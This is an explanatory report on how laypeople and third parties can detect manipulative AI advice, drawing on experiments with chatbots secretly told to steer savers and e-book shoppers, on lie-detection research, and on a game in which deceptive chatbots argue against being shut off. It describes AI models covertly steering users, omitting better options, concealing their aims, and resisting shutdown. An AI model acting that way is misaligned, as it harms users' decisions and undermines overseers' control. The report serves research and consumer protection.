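# Detecting manipulative AI advice without expertise, and how third parties can intervene

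## What is manipulative AI advice, and why is it hard for a layperson to judge?

Manipulative AI advice steers a person toward a choice by bypassing their judgement or hiding the advice's purpose. People ask general-purpose chatbots, and assistants run by banks and shops, about money, health, work and relationships. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) cites an Opinium survey of 836 UK retail investors in which 54% had used AI to get investment information. People often ask because they cannot answer the question themselves, which also makes it hard for them to check the reply.

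In an experiment that Greubel and colleagues ran in spring 2026, participants set up a savings plan with regular payments and then chose between two index funds. Both funds tracked the same invented index, so only the fees differed. The first fund took 2 currency units out of every payment and 9% of the final sum, while the second took 6 units and 3%. Once the saver has fixed the size of the payment, one fund comes out ahead whatever the index does, even though the fees look like a trade-off. For each payment of 100 units, the second fund leaves 91.18 units after both fees (94, less 3%) and the first leaves 89.18, before any growth. The first fund is better for payments below about 67 units, such as 45.

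Some of the savers could first chat with an AI adviser. The researchers randomly assigned it a fund to promote and instructed it to "subtly steer" undecided savers toward that fund, never to mention that it was committed to promoting it, and to do no calculations unless the saver asked for a simple one. A saver with 100 units might read, correctly, that the first fund takes less out of each payment, and choose it even though it is the worse product. About 64% of savers without advice picked the better fund, compared with 34% of those whose chatbot promoted the worse one.

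### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion is any influence meant to change what a person believes or does, including good reasons openly given. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses a person's reasoning or hides its aim, whether or not any statement is false. Deception is narrower still, and means deliberately causing someone to hold a false belief. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) nests the three terms in much this way for Google DeepMind's experiments on manipulation. It contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, where the aims are open and the person changes their mind only if the evidence holds up when they examine it.

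Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, updated 2026) sorts most accounts into three families: influence that bypasses reason, trickery, and pressure. One popular view is that manipulation is hidden influence. That fits the fund chatbot well but fits nagging and guilt trips badly, because the target usually knows what is going on. A relative who looked only for hidden influence would miss the manipulation if a companion chatbot openly made its user feel guilty for logging off.

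Manipulation does not require a lie either. A surgeon can describe the same operation as having a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate, and some evidence suggests that patients agree more readily when they hear the first. Choosing what to mention can also influence a decision. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) randomly marked one book in five as sponsored and had 2,012 people choose an e-book, most of them with help from a chatbot. When the researchers told the models to promote the sponsored books, the models rarely fabricated anything. Instead, they wrote about 67 more words about each sponsored book than about the others, and attached caveats and warnings to the alternatives. Those caveats, and the flat descriptions of rival books, were more closely associated with a sponsored choice than any praise of the sponsored title,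 though this is only a correlation because the models picked their own tactics. Salvi and colleagues call the pattern "selective neglect". A fact-checker would find little to correct in such a conversation, because the fault lies in what the chatbot left out about the other books.

Manipulation can cause two kinds of harm. Process harm is the damage done to a person's reasoning when someone bypasses it, and outcome harm is the bad decision. Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation always involves process harm but only sometimes outcome harm, since the attempt may fail or may push the person toward a choice that happens to suit them. The fund experiment includes manipulation with and without outcome harm. Because a random draw chose the fund, roughly half of the chatbots steered savers toward the *better* product, under the same secret instruction. Those savers were not worse off financially,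 but only by luck, since they would probably have trusted the same chatbot if the draw had gone the other way.

Whether manipulation is illegal tends to depend on its outcome. Akbulut and colleagues read Article 5 of the EU's AI Act as prohibiting manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A daughter could object to how a chatbot talks to her father, while a regulator who reads the same conversation and counts his losses could disagree that anything has gone wrong.

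### Where steering comes from

A hidden incentive is a goal that an adviser pursues without disclosing it. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) sorts these goals into five kinds: keeping the user dependent, putting productivity above wellbeing, extracting personal data, selling something, and shaping what the user believes about a public question. In one everyday example, a user writes that they feel alone, and a chatbot with the hidden goal of keeping users dependent presents itself as the only place to turn. In another, a user asks whether mental health apps help, and the reply favors paid tools over free habits.

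The goal often comes from the standing instructions of an operator, a business that builds a service on a model, commonly somebody else's. The user never sees these instructions. The fund chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. When Greubel and colleagues neutrally asked that model to identify the better fund, it answered correctly 99% of the time. The model could therefore give good advice, but a few lines of instructions made it mislead the saver. Such instructions usually serve a commercial interest, like a commission or a sponsor's fee. A company can also pursue that interest without explicit sales instructions, for instance by tuning a chatbot to keep people talking.

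AI advice can also steer people when no one is trying to sell them anything. Developers train models partly on human ratings of their answers, and people tend to like being agreed with. This leads to sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) lists related side effects of this training, including models that defend wrong claims too persuasively and models that withhold information. Researchers disagree about whether to call this manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues reserve the word for deliberate influence, while Srivastav and colleagues go by the output's effect on the user and set aside what, if anything, the model intends. The second approach seems more useful to someone deciding whether to leave a job on a chatbot's encouragement, because they cannot inspect anyone's intentions.

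The last source is a criminal who deploys the system, for example as the friendly front of an investment fraud. This takes little skill. Srivastav and colleagues produced ten kinds of covert influence, including commercial and emotional manipulation, using two small, freely available models. They relied on prompts, templates and simple rules, without altering the models.

Manipulation has to be distinguished from honest error, which is hard for a layperson to do. *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "banal deception" for output that misleads people although the system does not aim to. Of the 220 people surveyed about ChatGPT, more than half had encountered oversimplified answers and 42% outdated ones. Some honest errors even look like a sales pitch, and would make a client suspect that a human adviser was earning a commission. According to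 the University of St.Gallen's *Be careful: financial advice from AI comes with risks*, ordinary chatbots favoured stock picking and actively managed funds over plain index funds, so the portfolios they suggested had higher fees than the benchmark. Telling the chatbot "I don't want to pay management fees" helped only a little.

Some errors cannot be seen from within a single conversation. Stanford Graduate School of Business reported that AI models recommended less stock exposure to women than to men even when the prompts were identical, and that women overall received advice that would leave them nearly $60,000 poorer by retirement. The researchers could not tell whether this came from bias in the training data or from defensible assumptions about lifespan and risk. A woman reading only her own answer could not see the gap. Even a consistent pattern does not reliably distinguish steering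 for profit from error, because errors can also lean in one direction, as they did in the St.Gallen portfolios.

### Why results do not settle the matter

Economists studied this problem long before chatbots. They distinguish search goods, which a buyer can judge by inspection, from experience goods, which a buyer can judge after use. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give clothes as an example of the first and wine as an example of the second. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, which are services whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving them.

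The result of an expert's work does not prove whether the expert acted properly. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes a garage that replaces a car's whole engine when the car needs only a small adjustment. The car runs, so the owner cannot tell that the replacement was unnecessary. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* adds the reverse case, in which a wisdom tooth starts to ache although it was in perfect condition at the last check-up. The pain does not prove that the dentist neglected the tooth. Knowledge appears to offer some protection. Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than a physician or a member of a physician's family to undergo one of seven major operations, though doctors may also differ from their patients in how much they want surgery.

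This theory originally described mechanics and doctors, and applying it to AI is an inference, but it fits the fund case closely. For a saver paying in 100 units, the gap between the two funds is about 2%. In any single period the index either rose by 30% or fell by 10%, with the rise more likely. Most savers in the worse fund would therefore finish with more than they put in, and would have no second account to compare it with. Real savers wait far longer. Over thirty years, a difference of a fraction of a percentage point in annual fees can compound into a large loss, and by then few people will remember what a chatbot recommended. Advice about a career or a marriage is even harder to judge afterwards, because many other things affect the outcome and nobody can see how the alternative would have turned out.

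Early results can even make people worse at judging advice. In the three experiments in *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025), 1,176 participants received investment recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional, and they followed ChatGPT's more readily. That preference weakened once they saw interim results for their investments, because the results distracted them from the quality of the recommendation.

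Laypeople can easily check plenty of AI advice. For example, someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula can find out within a minute whether it works. Advice is harder to judge when feedback is slow or ambiguous, as it is for many of the questions where bad advice does the most damage.

### Noticing, knowing and resisting

"Seeing through" an AI adviser can mean three different things: noticing that it is steering you, knowing that its advice is wrong, or resisting the advice by choosing something else. None of these guarantees the others. A saver who works out the fees will spot the worse fund without suspecting that the adviser has secret instructions. Salvi and colleagues warned some e-book shoppers about promotion and showed them "Sponsored" labels. These shoppers identified the promoted books about twice as well as shoppers who got no warning, but chose those books almost as often as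 the unwarned shoppers did.

People can also resist manipulation without noticing it or knowing anything about the subject if they distrust every chatbot, but they then lose the benefit of good advice. For *AI Financial Advice* (2026), researchers asked a representative sample of adults to write their own requests for guidance on spending and investing, and put these to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Following the answers would have brought most of these people's behaviour closer to what economic theory prescribes, with broader investment in diversified funds and sizeable savings buffers.

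Measuring the first two tasks takes more than counting successes. For noticing, the hit rate is the share of manipulative cases that a person or detector correctly flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of honest cases that they wrongly flag. Both are needed, because a user who flags everything has a perfect hit rate but can't distinguish manipulative advice from honest advice. The base rate is the share of all examined cases that are manipulative. When it is low, even a careful detector can flag more honest cases than manipulative ones, as Srivastav and colleagues found for automated detectors.

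### Who else could notice

A third party is anyone outside the conversation who might notice manipulative advice or intervene. Researchers have barely tested third parties on AI advice, so we have to infer what each one can see based on their role.

Relatives and friends know what would be out of character for the user. They may hear a new certainty about some investment, or learn that the user has already made a decision, but they rarely see the chat unless the user shows it to them. A professional adviser, such as an accountant or a doctor, sees the decision and has the knowledge to judge it. In the fund case, an adviser with a calculator could establish in a minute that the saver had picked the wrong product, but would not know why. A bank sees the amount and recipient of a payment and whether it breaks from the customer's habits, but not the reasoning that led to it.

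AI companies are in the opposite position. The developer of a model, or the operator running a service on it, may have the conversation, the standing instructions and the records of many other users, but know almost nothing about the person's savings or health beyond what they typed. Regulators usually see the least at the time, but may see the most later if they have the power to demand records and compare thousands of conversations. Only a comparison on that scale would reveal a pattern like the gap between the advice given to men and to women.

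The companies therefore hold most of the evidence that would show whether steering took place. In a University of Bayreuth press release (2026), Herweg argued that the objectives built into a system and the economic interests behind it ultimately matter most, and Salvi and colleagues note that these systems are hard to audit without access to their objectives and logs. The companies may also have an interest in what that evidence shows. In one version of the fund experiment, the chatbot came from the saver's own bank, and the participant playing the bank earned a bonus whenever the saver chose the promoted fund.

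## How well do people detect lies told by other people?

For decades, psychologists have tested whether people can tell when someone is lying. Nearly all of this research concerns human liars, so we have to infer how it applies to AI advice, but it is the largest body of evidence on what people can spot without help. In the usual experiment, researchers record some people telling the truth and others lying, then ask volunteers to watch or listen to the recordings and judge whether each statement is a lie. Normally half of the statements are lies, so a volunteer who guesses will be right about 50% of the time.

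*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 reports of experiments in which 24,483 people judged whether 4,435 speakers were lying. The judges were right 54% of the time on average, correctly identifying 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies. In a typical study, about 40 people each judged 16 statements, most under a minute long, by 16 strangers. The judges had no training or equipment and could not look anything up.

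The judges correctly identified 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies. This gap reflects truth bias, the tendency to judge statements true more often than the evidence warrants. The judges called 53% of the lies true, so they answered "true" about 57% of the time overall. Someone who answered "true" at random 57% of the time would get 57% of truths and 43% of lies right. The judges' ability to tell lies from truths added only four percentage points to each.

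Bond and DePaulo argue that people do have some ability to detect lies. The judges beat chance consistently enough that the effect is larger than about 60% of those that social psychologists study. But this ability is little help to someone deciding whether to believe one particular adviser. The judges correctly identified 47% of lies and mistook 39% of true statements for lies. If 50 out of every 1,000 statements were lies, a judge with those rates would catch about 24 of them and wrongly flag about 370 true statements.

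There is little evidence that some people are better at detecting lies than others. Science News' *Lie defectives* describes a further analysis by Bond and DePaulo in which people's scores clustered around 54%. The best individual scored about 75%, no higher than the best score expected from guessing.

Professional experience does not seem to help either. Bond and DePaulo found that police officers, judges, psychiatrists, auditors and other professionals did no better than people without their background in 19 studies where both groups judged the same statements. *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection* (Cash, Dianiska and Lane, 2019) gives the average accuracy across the wider literature as 54.51% for experts and 53.31% for novices. That gap almost disappears when Bond and DePaulo adjust for other differences between the studies.

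Some researchers have reported that certain groups, including Secret Service agents, are unusually good at detecting lies. Cash and colleagues note that critics attribute these results to chance. *How People Really Suspect and Discover Lies* (Novotny, Carr and colleagues, 2017) cites evidence that certain officers do much better when the stakes are high. The chance explanation fits the pooled data better, although many of the pooled studies used trivial lies.

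### Why watching the speaker helps so little

People may detect lies poorly because they look for the wrong signs, or because liars show only weak signs. Cash and colleagues cite a survey of 58 countries in which most respondents in 51 of them thought that liars avoid eye contact. But gaze, blinking and stumbling speech are unrelated to lying, and even the better signs, such as a higher voice or wider pupils, are only weakly related to it. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail?*, tested both explanations and concluded that the weakness of the signs limits accuracy more than people's mistaken beliefs do. If they are right, teaching people better signs cannot help much.

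Bond and DePaulo suggest that most liars easily justify their lies to themselves, although people picture liars as tormented by guilt. People who do look tormented are often just afraid that nobody will believe them, so an honest person with a lot at stake can look like a liar. When volunteers watched speakers on silent video, they judged 54% of statements truthful if the speaker had no special reason to want to be believed, but only 47% if the speaker did.

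People may detect lies better if they ignore the speaker's manner. *Does Biasing Nonverbal Information Deteriorate* (Verschuere, 2024) follows up experiments in which people performed at chance when they judged intuitively, but could consistently tell lies from truths when the researchers told them to consider only how detailed a statement was.

### Truth-default theory

In truth-default theory, the communication researcher Timothy Levine (2014) argues that people usually believe a statement because it does not occur to them that it might be dishonest, not because they have weighed it and concluded that it is honest. Levine describes experiments by David Clare in which participants heard true and false statements, some of them implausible, and wrote down what they were thinking. When nobody had raised the subject of honesty beforehand, fewer than 5% mentioned it.

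Levine regards this default as useful because conversation would stop if listeners scrutinised every sentence, and because most of what people say is honest. In a representative survey of 1,000 Americans, the most common number of lies respondents admitted to for the previous 24 hours was zero, and a few prolific liars told most of the lies. Someone who believes everyone will therefore usually be right, but will occasionally be deceived.

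Something has to happen before a person leaves the default. Levine lists five triggers:

- the listener sees a motive for the speaker to lie
- the speaker's manner seems dishonest
- the story contradicts itself
- the story conflicts with something the listener knows
- another person warns the listener

Motive seems to strongly affect whether people believe a statement. In three experiments, participants believed almost every confession of wrongdoing but often doubted denials, since a guilty person has an obvious reason to deny wrongdoing and an innocent person has little reason to confess.

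A strong enough trigger makes listeners suspicious, and they start to look for evidence. They need more evidence to conclude that the speaker is lying than to become suspicious. A client who learns that a financial adviser earns commission may doubt a recommendation for a while, find nothing definite, and go back to trusting the adviser. Levine expects this because people do not stay suspicious indefinitely.

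The theory also explains why accuracy depends on the share of lies in a sample. Levine and his colleague Hee Sun Park calculate overall accuracy as accuracy for truths multiplied by the share of truths, plus accuracy for lies multiplied by the share of lies. The table applies this formula to Bond and DePaulo's figures of 61% for truths and 47% for lies, and to someone who believes everything.

| Share of statements that are lies | Correct judgements at the laboratory rates | Correct judgements by someone who believes everything |
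|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 90% |
| 50% | 54% | 50% |
| 90% | 48% | 10% |

When lies are rare, someone who believes everything they are told will be right much more often than participants in laboratory studies of lie detection, but will never catch a lie. A person can therefore have high overall accuracy and still have no defense against the one adviser who is dishonest.

Street disputes that belief is a default, and proposes that people make an educated guess when they lack good clues. They guess "honest", on this account, because honesty is common. If so, people who expect lies in some setting should lean toward disbelief, but Levine reports in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, a summary on his website, that he has never seen this in his own data. Levine and Street compare their theories in *Lie–truth judgments* and agree that the two make many of the same predictions about behaviour, despite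 proposing very different mental processes.

Researchers disagree about how general distrust affects lie detection, but neither side thinks it makes people better at telling lies from truths. Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, report that people became less accurate at judging both lies and truths when made distrustful. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, doubts their explanation and expects suspicious people to catch more lies but misjudge more truths, with no net gain. Bond and DePaulo's data fit Levine's expectation fairly well, since in studies where judges caught more of the lies, they also tended to disbelieve more of the truths.

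### How people discover real lies

Outside the laboratory, people rarely have to decide on the spot whether someone is lying. In 2002, Park, Levine and three colleagues asked students to recall a lie they had discovered and describe how they found out. *In their own words* (Junger, Koning and colleagues, 2023) summarises the answers. Information from other people exposed 32% of the lies, physical evidence 18% and an unprompted confession 8%. Many of the rest involved a combination of methods. The students discovered only 14.9% of the lies as they were being told. About 81% took more than an hour to discover, 60% more than a day and 40% more than a week. According to Novotny and colleagues, 2.4% of the students relied on the liar's words and behaviour alone.

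These students could only describe lies they had eventually discovered. The survey therefore leaves out lies that left no witnesses or evidence, and we can't use it to estimate what share of all lies people discover. The percentages also depend on the students' memories and on what researchers ask.

Novotny and colleagues demonstrated the second problem by asking one group of students how they had *discovered* a lie and another how they had come to *suspect* one. Behaviour accounted for 1.3% of the discoveries but 43.4% of the suspicions. Someone who sees a friend blush and hesitate may ask around, for example, and then get proof from a third person. Behaviour may therefore matter more than Park's figures imply, but the students who only suspected a lie may have been wrong.

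People do not seem to learn much from their own experience of discovering lies. Sánchez and Masip (2020), in *Do people detect deception the way they think they do?*, discuss research showing that people still believe behaviour gives liars away, even though they discovered past lies through evidence and other people.

### Higher stakes, better questions and training

Critics have long objected that laboratory volunteers tell trivial lies and that nobody gets to question them. The first objection is the weaker one. Bond and DePaulo cite research on lies by murderers, lies to romantic partners and lies during criminal interrogations, and report that accuracy stays within a few points of 50% for high-stakes lies too. In experiments that directly varied the liar's motivation, motivated liars were slightly easier to detect, but comparisons across the whole literature showed no such difference.

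The complaint about questioning is much stronger. In an article for the National Communication Association, Levine explains that a realistic experiment must let people choose whether to lie and give them a reason to want to be believed. Participants in his experiments think they are joining a study of teamwork, but their partner secretly works for the researchers. When Levine and his colleagues let experts question potential cheaters freely, the experts were right more than 90% of the time. Experts who only watch do no better than students, so the advantage came from knowing what to ask. Levine also warns that badly chosen questions can push accuracy below chance.

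Good questions produce answers that the questioner can check. Suppose a manager has a receipt that places an employee at a restaurant. If she shows it to him immediately, he can invent a story that fits it. If she first asks where he was, he may tell a lie that the receipt contradicts. Interviewers call withholding evidence in this way the strategic use of evidence. It only works if the questioner has information and the liar doesn't realize it. In ten studies that Levine cites, judges became substantially more accurate when they could compare a statement with what they knew about the situation.

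Unexpected questions work by catching the liar unprepared. Cash and colleagues describe research by Aldert Vrij in which interviewers asked people, for example, to sketch the layout of a place they said they had visited. The researchers used the answers to classify 80% of liars and truth-tellers correctly. In Cash and colleagues' own experiments, a total of 241 students watched speakers describe or deny simple actions. The students were more likely to believe statements that the speaker had rehearsed, whether true or false.

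Street describes the benefit of lie-detection training as modest. Training people to spot a specific kind of deception may be more useful. Junger and colleagues mention a review of training against online deception in which some methods improved performance by at least one standard deviation, an unusually large effect. A likely reason is that people can learn what a fake bank website looks like, whereas liars have no comparable facial sign to learn.

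### Friends, partners and onlookers

Some familiarity with a speaker helps people detect lies a little. Judges were right 55.9% of the time when they had seen the speaker before, compared with 52.3% when they had not. Bond and DePaulo report that even between long-term acquaintances, accuracy stays within a few percentage points of 50%.

Vrij (2004) discusses why closeness doesn't help people detect lies. Partners grow confident that they can read each other, so they put less effort into checking. They may also know so much about each other that they fall back on rough shortcuts. Another obstacle is that showing distrust can do a lot of harm between spouses or old friends. Ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) argue that people register some lies without becoming aware of them, and that the sense of being lied to reaches consciousness when missing a lie would do more harm than showing distrust.

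Onlookers are less trusting than the people in the conversation. Across the studies that Bond and DePaulo collected, people judged their own conversation partner truthful about 65% of the time, while onlookers judged the speaker truthful about 56% of the time. Onlookers were slightly more accurate across the literature as a whole, but the 11 studies that compared the two positions directly found no significant difference. A daughter who watches her father talk to a salesman would probably be more suspicious than he is but not much better at telling whether the salesman is lying, so she can help more by finding information elsewhere.

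### People who nearly fell for fraud

Fraud tests people's ability to detect lies when real money is at stake and the liars chose to lie. Junger and colleagues surveyed 2,864 Dutch adults about frauds in 2020, most of them online. They asked people to explain in their own words why they had escaped or what might have saved them.

Among those who escaped, 69% mentioned knowing about fraud. They recognised the trick because, for example, they knew their bank would never ask for details by email. A mistake, such as a bill for something they had never ordered, alerted 28%, and 26% had a vague sense that something was wrong. Some used private knowledge that the fraudster could not have. One respondent, for example, knew that their father would never act as the message claimed. Only 7.8% looked for further information, including 5.5% who contacted other people and 2.2% who contacted their bank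 or card company.

About 40% of the people who lost out to fraud thought it could have been prevented. Their suggestions included seeking information (25%), paying more attention (19%) and action by someone else, such as stricter checks by an online marketplace (16%).

Junger and colleagues compared fraud victims with people who had escaped a fraud, and concluded that knowledge of fraud protects people best. People who relied on knowledge were 0.43 times as likely to become victims, while every other strategy was associated with a likelihood at least 1.6 times higher. People probably call their bank when a fraud is convincing, and convincing frauds succeed more often, so this result doesn't mean that calling the bank is dangerous. The two groups also met different frauds. A third of the escapes involved phishing, which is often easy to recognise, whereas most victims had paid for goods that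 never arrived or were a scam.

Knowing about fraud is also different from knowing about the subject it involves. Junger and colleagues cite research in which victims of investment fraud knew more about finance than other people. That knowledge may have made them overconfident. And knowledge of particular warning signs goes out of date. Spelling mistakes used to give away many fraudulent emails, but fraudsters have since improved their writing.

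### Applying this to text from an AI

Seeing an adviser does little to help people detect lies. Bond and DePaulo found that people judged transcripts more accurately than silent video, and about as accurately as video with sound. A chatbot has no face and does not get nervous, but facial expressions and nervousness are poor guides to whether a person is lying.

Some methods that work on people are unlikely to work on a chatbot. Detail helps identify honest human accounts, but a language model can produce any amount of it, true or false. Unexpected questions are hard for a person who has rehearsed one story, but a model composes every answer as it goes. A chatbot is also less likely to confess. The one in the index-fund experiment was instructed not to reveal its aim, and it had no conscience or friendship that might have made it reconsider.

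Some of Levine's triggers for suspicion may be missing when advice comes from a chatbot. People grow suspicious when they can see a motive, and Bond and DePaulo note that jurors discount an expert's testimony after learning that someone paid for it. A chatbot user may not think of a motive, because the chat doesn't mention the operator's commission. Other people exposed about a third of the lies that Park's students remembered, but they usually know nothing about a user's conversation with a chatbot. A dishonest financial adviser may have former clients in the same town who talk about their losses. A chatbot's users could compare its answers in the same way, but they rarely know one another or ask the same question.

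A written conversation with an AI has the advantage of leaving an exact record, which the user can reread, show to somebody else or compare with an outside source months later. Doubting a machine is also less socially risky than doubting a spouse, which might weaken truth bias, although someone who has grown attached to a companion chatbot may be reluctant to doubt it too.

The case for trusting people by default rests on the fact that most people are honest and a few tell most of the lies. It is harder to apply to chatbots, because an operator can change a chatbot's instructions for every customer overnight. Years of good answers would not protect customers from such a change, and might make them less careful.

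A reader can check an adviser's claims against outside evidence without deciding whether a machine can lie. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* explains that a false statement is not a lie if the speaker believes it, but that a fact-checker can still show it is false. Omissions like those of the e-book chatbots are harder to check. Levine counts deliberate omission as deception, but researchers have studied it far less than outright lying. The 54% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often a reader would notice that a chatbot had left out the better option.

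## Do users notice when an AI adviser is steering them?

The most direct evidence comes from the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues. The 2,012 shoppers were American adults who regularly read e-books, and about three quarters of them used an AI assistant at least a few times a week. Each chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 popular Kindle titles and expected to receive it after the study. One book in five was sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

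The researchers randomly assigned each shopper to one of five versions of the shop:

- a search engine that listed sponsored books at the top of each page
- a chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally
- a chatbot with instructions to persuade shoppers to choose sponsored books
- the same persuading chatbot, with a warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book
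- a chatbot with instructions to persuade shoppers without letting them notice

After choosing, the shoppers said whether they had sensed any bias or promotion. If they had, they pointed out the books they thought the system had favoured. A shopper's detection score was the share of those books that were sponsored, so someone who pointed out four books, three of them sponsored, scored 75%. Shoppers who had sensed nothing scored zero.

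| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Sensed bias | Accuracy of those who sensed bias | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Persuading chatbot with concealment | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

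Replacing the search engine with a neutral chatbot made no reliable difference to what people chose, but instructing the chatbot to persuade more than doubled the share of sponsored choices. Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models the chatbots ran on, which came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

### Most shoppers never became suspicious

Only 22.3% of shoppers sensed any bias in the persuading chatbot, but those who did correctly identified the promoted books about 80% of the time. Together, these results give the average detection score of 17.9%. Most of the shoppers who sensed no bias missed it because they never started looking for it, as Levine's truth-default theory would predict.

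The other 78% might not have done equally well if someone had alerted them, because the shoppers who sensed bias may have been more attentive or may have had a chatbot that pushed unusually hard. Many more of the warned shoppers sensed bias, and their accuracy was even higher, but the labels had already told them which books were sponsored, so their results don't show how well the 78% would have done with only an alert.

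The detection score is also generous, because a shopper who pointed out one sponsored book and missed three others scored 100%. The survey asked everyone whether they had sensed bias, and that question may have first made some people consider it. Shoppers at home don't get that prompt.

About 11% of shoppers reported bias even when the chatbot described every book neutrally. The shop did show the sponsored books first, so these reports were not strictly false alarms. But these shoppers were right about only 38% of the books they pointed out, so many of them were probably guessing. The share who reported bias was only four percentage points higher with the concealing chatbot than with the neutral one, a difference that could be chance.

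Concealment made the chatbot less persuasive. When told to stay unnoticed, the models described rival books more fully and tied fewer of the sponsored books to the shopper's tastes. Sponsored choices fell from 61.2% to 40.7%, still 14 points above the neutral chatbot's rate. Compared with the neutral chatbot, both the open and concealed versions produced roughly three extra sponsored choices for every extra shopper who sensed bias. The estimate for the concealed version is rough, but it suggests an operator can lower the risk of discovery by accepting fewer sales.

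### Why labels changed so little

The warning and labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 points. The data are compatible with anything from a 15-point fall to a 4-point rise, so the labels may have helped somewhat or not at all. They did not change how the models argued, except that the models sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

60% of these shoppers sensed no bias, even though the researchers had told them beforehand that the chatbot would promote some of the books. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's arguments. A shopper may know that a book is sponsored and still take the chatbot's lukewarm description of a competing book as an honest opinion. Alternatively, some shoppers may not have thought of openly declared advertising as bias. If so, the detection score of 35.1% understates what they knew. That would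 be more worrying in one respect, because more people would have known about the promotion and followed it anyway.

### After the shoppers learned the truth

The researchers first offered each shopper a choice between the book and $1 in cash. They then explained the experiment, identified the sponsored books and offered the same choice again. The share of people who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion versions, compared with about 1 point for the search engine. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had genuinely convinced people, and that most of this conviction remained after the disclosure.

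The 5-point fall understates the reaction, because most shoppers had already taken the dollar and had no book to give up. About 460 people in the three persuasion versions had first kept their book. After the explanation, 73 of them, or about one in six, took the cash. Some of the 460 had chosen a book that nobody was promoting, so they had no reason to reconsider.

It is also doubtful that shoppers were genuinely convinced. Across the experiment, nearly two thirds gave up their book for $1, although the average catalogue price was $7.40. People in the persuasion versions kept their books about as often as everyone else, which shows that they valued them no less, but few people in any version seem to have valued their book much.

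The experiment also could not show how many people would have chosen differently if they had known about the steering, because the only alternative was the dollar. The researchers had picked the sponsored books at random from lists of readers' favourites, so these were as good as the others on average, and keeping one was often sensible. Someone who learned that a chatbot had steered them into a bad pension would have a much stronger reason to switch.

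Shoppers who had seen the warning and labels gave up their books at about the same rate as the others. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that these shoppers learned something from the full explanation that they had not learned from the labels.

### Players who knew that a chatbot might lie

Most e-book shoppers failed to notice the steering because they did not suspect anything. *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) tested people who were suspicious from the start. Visitors to an Italian science festival played a detective game in which they had to decide which of two chatbots, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was guilty. In one case, the chatbots were suspected of sending an offensive message from the festival's email account. The researchers allowed one chatbot to lie, instructed the other always to tell the truth, and told both to convince the player not to shut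 them off. Players could ask each chatbot up to four questions before deciding.

The players picked out the deceptive chatbot in 235 of 415 completed games, or 56.6%, when guessing would have given 50%. They probably had a slight ability to spot it, and their accuracy was close to the 54% average that Bond and DePaulo found for lies told by people.

Asking more questions did not help. Players who used all eight questions were right 56.4% of the time. In about two thirds of games, players asked both chatbots nearly the same questions, which made no clear difference. Players who directly accused a chatbot of lying were right 50.6% of the time, compared with 60.2% for those who did not. Players who were already stuck may have been more likely to make an accusation, so this doesn't prove that accusations backfire.

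Questions about details such as access logs did not seem to help either. Both chatbots knew the facts of the case, so players could not catch a liar by holding back evidence. Players also had nothing outside the conversation to check the answers against.

The wording of the answers did contain clues. The deceptive chatbot asked the player roughly three times as many questions, used nearly twice as many hedging words such as "perhaps", and gave slightly shorter answers. Candussio and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier on these features, and it identified the deceptive chatbot 75.6% of the time. Picking the chatbot that used fewer words would have been right 60.8% of the time, also better than the players did.

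The comparison is slightly unfair because the researchers trained the classifier on games where they already knew the answer, while a player learned the answer only after deciding. The classifier's results show that the text contained useful clues, but a first-time player could hardly have known what they were.

Teaching people these clues could even do harm, because which clues signal manipulation depends on the situation. The persuading chatbots described the rival e-books briefly and with caveats, so a shopper who had learned from the detective game to distrust short, hedged answers would probably have turned away from those books and toward the sponsored ones.

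### Warned players and unwarned shoppers

The two experiments seem to conflict. Shoppers who suspected the chatbot could usually say which books it was promoting, but players who had every reason to be suspicious could barely identify the liar.

One likely reason is that a chatbot selling something, such as a book, has to keep recommending it, so a reader who looks for a favourite can usually find one. A lie about who sent an email need not leave any such pattern. The suspicious shoppers had also become suspicious on their own, in many cases presumably because they had seen something specific, whereas the players were suspicious because they had been told to be in the rules of the game.

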